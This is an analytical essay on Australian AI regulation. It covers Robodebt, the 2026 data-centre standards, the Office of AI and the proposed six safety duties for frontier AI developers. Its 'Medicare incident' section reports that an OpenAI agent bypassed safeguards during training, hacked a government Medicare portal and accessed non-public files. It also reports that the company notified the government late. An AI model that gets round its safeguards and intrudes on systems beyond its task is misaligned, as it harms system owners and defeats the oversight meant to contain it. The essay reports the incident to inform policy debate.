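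She will soon be able to find out slightly more under privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what personal information they use. She could then learn that an employer uses such software, but not why it rejected her. In 2022 the Attorney-General's Department proposed letting people request meaningful information about how these decisions are made, and the Australian Government was still considering the proposal in April 2026. Most businesses with a turnover below A$3 million are exempt from the Privacy Act.

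### What the law did about Robodebt

The best-known Australian failure of automated decision-making was Robodebt, a government scheme that began in 2015. It averaged welfare recipients' annual income from tax records across every fortnight, as though people always earned the same amount, and demanded repayment when the averages did not match the earnings recipients had reported. Recipients often had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing.

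Existing law was enough to defeat the scheme, without a new law on automation. In 2019 the Federal Court declared one of these debts invalid, with the government's consent, and in 2020 the government promised to repay more than A$700 million. But the scheme had run for about four years before the court's order, and many people had already paid. The court could undo a debt after somebody challenged it, which is a poor substitute for checking the calculation before demanding payment.

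In July 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. The government accepted the recommendation but was still developing the framework in April 2026. That delay supports Shoebridge's complaint that the government responds too slowly, and it also shows a risk of fixing laws one at a time.

Robodebt is a weaker argument for an AI act because the scheme relied on simple averaging, which a law about AI might not cover. The government intends its framework to apply to any technology, so it could cover both a crude formula and an advanced model. On this point, the Productivity Commission is right that a law tied to one technology can create loopholes.

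### Whether one act would fill the gaps

Shoebridge therefore has good grounds for saying that existing law has gaps, but he needs a further argument that one act is the best way to fill them. The ADM+S Centre supplied one when it called for an overarching AI law to make existing laws usable, because the same difficulty in tracing responsibility arises in many fields. Duties to keep records and share information along the supply chain could help a discrimination claim, a consumer complaint and a privacy investigation, without parliament having to solve the problem separately for each.

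The commission answered that mandatory guardrails would be too rigid, and that they would burden some high-risk uses where responsibility was already clear and not be enough in others. Records alone would not compensate the job applicant. She would still need a right to see them, or a regulator willing to investigate for her. Parliament could provide either by amending discrimination law, and might then not need a new agency. But it would have to decide whether to do the same for privacy, consumer and workplace law, and the experience since Robodebt suggests that this could take years.

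To save time, the Human Technology Institute recommended a quick, high-level gap analysis and reform of the most important existing laws, alongside work on the guardrails. The commission objected that the government would be designing the guardrails without knowing the results. That is a reasonable concern about an act's final wording, but hardly a reason to stop drafting one. The commission asked for the reviews "as soon as possible" but set no date, so a government could keep reviewing indefinitely and still claim to be following its advice.

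The commission's method may not suit the most advanced AI models. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research body, accepted that the method could work for some forms of AI but argued that advanced AI was different because it is general-purpose and its future capabilities are uncertain. A gap analysis starts with a particular use, such as diagnosing patients or ranking job applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know in advance how customers will use it, and a hospital, a bank and a school can all use it at the same time. The regulators of those sectors can supervise the organisations that use the model, but may have no authority over how the developer tests it before release.

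## Mandatory standards without a general AI act

The government had decided against an AI act, but in July 2026 it announced binding rules for large data centres and for the use of creative work to train AI. In November it announced binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models, whose testing the sector regulators may have no authority to supervise. Unlike the guardrails proposed in 2024, none of these rules would cover high-risk AI across the economy.

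### The July speech

In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese (2026) promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI. He aimed to bring the legislation to parliament early in 2027.

Most of the detail concerned large data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Their operators would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid;
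- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

The government had published expectations for data centres in March, but *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, pointed out that these were only guidance. The standards would make them law.

These obligations deal with the physical effects of AI. A data centre could meet all of them while running software that discriminates against job applicants. Albanese started there because AI companies need land and energy, which lets Australia set its terms before they build. He thought the world had acted a decade too late on social media. Australia doesn't have this bargaining power over a developer that serves Australian customers from computers overseas. The standards are also partly an investment policy. *AI in Australia's interests*,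 the media release that accompanied the speech, said they would speed up approvals.

Albanese said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI unless the artist controls the use and the price. He called anything less "theft", as the Senate committee had in 2024. The government also continued to rule out a text and data mining exemption, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The exemption would let developers copy works for training without permission. But Albanese did not explain how an artist would discover that a company had used her work, or how she would make a foreign company pay. If the training happened overseas, Australian copyright law might not apply to it.

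His main reason for not going further was that Australia might miss out on investment altogether if the government tried to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". He also wanted the flexibility to learn from other countries and to deal with problems as they arose.

This argument works better against the Greens' 2025 platform, which might require an assessment for almost any AI, than against an AI act in general. The 2024 proposals did not try to anticipate every risk either. Albanese also expected mandatory rules for data centres to attract investors by making approvals clearer and faster, so he needed to explain why mandatory rules for high-risk AI would drive investors away. One possible answer is that the data centre rules bind a few very large operators and offer them something in return, while an act could bind thousands of employers.

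### The Office of AI

Albanese also established an Office of AI in his own department, effective that day. He said AI affected every minister's work, so the government had responded to it "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The office would coordinate the design of the standards and bring the ministers' work together. Shoebridge also complains that responsibility is scattered, but he draws a different conclusion.

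In a statement from the Australian Greens, he said a government serious about accountability would set up an independent regulator with real legal powers, not only "another door inside the PMs office for tech lobbyists". He called the office a power grab by a prime minister who did not want to face another "rogue Minister" with a vision for serious regulation. He presumably meant Husic, who had favoured an enforceable act.

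Shoebridge is right that a coordinating office cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product, though Albanese had not presented it as a regulator. His point about lobbyists is more speculative, because he named no company that had obtained a concession through the office, which is part of the prime minister's public service department, not his private political staff. Still, the office helps to design the standards, so a company that wants weaker ones has an obvious reason to lobby it. An independent regulator would not remove that problem, because a department would still draft the law that the regulator enforced.

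Shoebridge also objected to "providing government data for US AI companies", which he said raised questions of consent, privacy and surveillance. But in the speech, Albanese's examples of the information he wanted to spread widely were disaster warnings and travel advice, which the government already publishes. Repeating them through a chatbot harms nobody's privacy. The objection applies better to the National AI Plan, in which the government intended to make more Australian data available before it had reformed privacy law. It also fits Shoebridge's separate complaint that Palantir, an American data analysis company, works inside agencies that hold sensitive information, including Defence.

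Shoebridge's broadest criticism was that the government "still hasn't legislated a single enforceable protection". This is too sweeping, because parliament had amended the Criminal Code in 2024 to cover sexual deepfakes. But he was right that the government had legislated no general safety duties for AI developers, and the November announcement did not by itself change this.

In the same Greens statement, Sarah Hanson-Young called for a moratorium on building data centres until laws regulate their effects on energy, water, the environment and communities. She is the party's spokesperson for communications, arts and environment, and chairs an inquiry into AI data centres. Shoebridge's own remarks were about the regulator, guardrails and legal protections, any of which the government could agree to without pausing construction.

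SBS reported that Lizzie O'Shea, the chair of Digital Rights Watch and another critic of the technology companies, supported the office but feared that fast approvals for data centres would deepen public mistrust of AI. The opposition Liberal MP Andrew Hastie discussed the plans in a 2GB radio interview, *'We will miss out'* (2026). His warning in the title resembles Albanese's reason for leaving most risks out of the legislation.

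### Separate plans for everyday harms and advanced models

The government announced its priorities for consumer safety separately. The Attorney-General's Department listed a review of options in consumer law, covering shops that use surveillance to set prices and AI agents that buy things for people. It also listed the framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, which had been due since the Robodebt royal commission reported in 2023.

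Fraser complained that nobody had explained how these priorities fitted together or who would make sure they did. He also found it hard to see why consumer risks had become a priority when the Treasury had judged consumer law basically fit for AI only nine months earlier. This is better evidence of an incoherent response than Shoebridge has offered. But it doesn't show that an act is necessary, because an Office of AI with enough authority over ministers might also fix the problem.

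Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, described near-term harms as familiar work for consumer protection and regulation. He argued that risks from the most advanced models are harder because by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to act. This reason for treating those models differently departs substantially from the Productivity Commission's method, which requires evidence of a gap before the government writes a new rule. But existing law can also handle a familiar harm badly, as it does discrimination by hiring software.

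### The Medicare incident

When Albanese gave his July speech, his government did not know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website, a portal for Medicare statistics. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little or no supervision. The model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked the site in June, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

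OpenAI told the government in September, about three months later. The company said the incident was unintentional. The Queenslander reported that it did not compromise personal data, although EconoTimes reported in *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) that the agent accessed non-public as well as public files. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and warned that a similar one elsewhere could be more serious, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

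The incident makes it harder to argue that existing law is enough. A person who deliberately hacks a government website can expect prosecution, but here no person seems to have chosen the target. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, believed the criminal law needed updating and said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. No court has considered the case, so it remains uncertain how far existing law falls short.

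At the end of September the government told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems. It had also commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements. The prime minister's department ran this review with the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute, the security agencies and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review was not independent, because the incident had occurred at Services Australia.

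The review made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government published and accepted them all. They included asking the government to consider:

- making AI companies report safety incidents within a set time, including cases where a model misbehaves or an agent carries out a cyberattack;
- applying criminal penalties to very serious breaches of AI regulation;
- creating a "failure to prevent" offence.

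Under the proposed offence, a company would be criminally liable if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions instead of trying to prove that somebody intended the attack. But the government has agreed only to consider these changes to criminal law, so accepting the recommendations does not commit it to creating the offence.

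The government withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders cannot check his claim or find out how much the government's old systems were to blame.

### Six duties for frontier AI companies

Albanese announced the new safety rules on the same day as the recommendations. The government defines frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* set out what those operating in Australia would have to do:

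1. maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model;
2. identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
3. allow independent evaluation of the models;
4. notify the government rapidly when incidents occur;
5. publish their safety and security frameworks;
6. adapt as the government updates the standards.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments to inform the regulator's work, but would still not be a regulator itself. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test the models. This is a fair question, because the institute has a small budget and the companies it will assess can pay far more for the same skills.

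Two of the duties closely fit the Medicare incident. Security controls during development would apply to a model still in training, and a duty to notify "rapidly" would have made OpenAI's three-month delay a breach, though the government has yet to define the term. The duties would bind only companies operating in Australia, but an agent from a company with no Australian business could attack the same portal.

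Several of the duties resemble the 2024 guardrails on risk management, testing and transparency. The largest difference is who must follow them. The guardrails would have bound both the vendor of software that ranks job applicants and the employer using it. Under the November plan, neither company would have duties unless it developed frontier models. If the vendor built its product on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage serious risks, but nobody would have to check whether the finished product treated women and men alike.

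Angela Colantuono, who runs the Australian business of the software company SAP, welcomed the announcement but said the debate about frontier models had "consumed most of the oxygen", when organisations would get most of their practical benefit from AI already running inside businesses and agencies. SAP sells software to such organisations, so it has a commercial interest in directing attention there. Her description of where organisations use AI is still a reason to doubt that rules for frontier developers will be enough.

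### Penalties and timetable

The government has not set the penalties. The Queenslander reported that Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, told the news agency AAP that a separate bill before parliament, the digital duty of care, might serve as a guide to them. That bill would fine social media companies up to A$109.2 million if they fail to protect users from harmful content.

A fine of A$109.2 million is not very much for the largest AI companies. The European Union's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue for severe violations, a maximum that would exceed A$109.2 million for any company with revenue above A$2.73 billion. Shen also saw a danger in going too far, because companies can leave a small market like Australia more easily than they can leave Europe.

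Ed Santow expected civil penalties to be more useful than criminal ones. He compared the rules to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct attracts a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. Michael Duffy, a legal academic at Monash University, supported both but warned that it would be hard to prove fault and establish whether a harm was foreseeable. The published safety frameworks could help, since a regulator could compare what a company had promised with what it did.

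The duties will form part of the Australian Standards for AI. In July the government expected to legislate the standards early in 2027, but in November it gave no date for introducing the bill. It announced the duties before a parliamentary committee on AI had finished its work. That committee was reviewing whether existing laws are adequate and had to report by 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

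### Shoebridge's demands and the government's measures

The demands in this comparison date from before the November announcement, so they do not take account of any later change in Shoebridge's position.

| Shoebridge or the Greens asked for | The government has announced |
|---|---|
| An AI act | Legislation for data centres, AI training and frontier developers, but no general act |
| An independent regulator | A regulator for frontier AI companies only |
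| A Minister for AI | An Office of AI in the prime minister's department, with existing ministers keeping their roles |
| Impact assessments for AI that can negatively affect the public | Risk management and independent evaluation of frontier models |
| Protections for children | A digital duty of care bill, and separate work on the risks of chatbots |
| Protections for workers | Talks with employers, workers and unions |
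| Protections for creators | A promise that artists will control the use and price of their work in AI training |

Shoebridge has come closest to getting what he wanted on copyright and the regulator. In April the government was still stressing that the AI Safety Institute would not regulate anyone, but seven months later it promised a regulator. The Medicare incident seems to have persuaded the government more than his arguments did. The regulator's independence will depend on the legislation, including whether it lets ministers direct decisions about particular companies.

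The gap is widest for workers and for people affected by ordinary uses of AI. The Greens' assessments would examine how a system affects the public, wherever an organisation uses it. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Summary of proposal* also lists a "chain of accountability" for when AI causes harm. A frontier developer's own risk management is a poor substitute, because the developer cannot foresee how every employer or agency will use its model.

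On children, Shoebridge said in a September statement from the Australian Greens that he would look at whether the government's digital duty of care adequately addressed AI chatbots and agents, including the risk that they encourage extremism and risky behaviour. If it did not deal with AI, he said, it would "not meet the moment".

The bill's main penalties are for social media companies. Whether it passes Shoebridge's test therefore depends on whether its duties also apply to private conversations with a chatbot, where there may be no other user and no public post to remove. In July Albanese had mentioned the duty of care and the risks that chatbots pose to children as separate work, which is some reason to doubt that the bill alone will satisfy Shoebridge, even if it covers AI content shared on social media.

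Shoebridge may have a chance to ask for more when the standards reach the Senate. When the Senate first sat after the 2025 election, Labor held 29 of its 76 seats, the Coalition 27 and the Greens 10. A bill needs 39 votes if every senator takes part, which is what Labor and the Greens had together. On those numbers Labor needs votes from outside the party, but the Coalition could supply them instead of the Greens. The other ten senators, who range from One Nation on the right to independents on the left, could supply them only if all ten agreed.

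The Greens could therefore bargain for wider duties or a more independent regulator, but their position would be much weaker if the Coalition were willing to pass a narrow bill. If the government refused to extend the rules beyond frontier companies, the Greens would also have to decide whether to vote for the bill anyway. Joining the Coalition to reject it would leave Australia without even a narrower version of the regulator Shoebridge has asked for.
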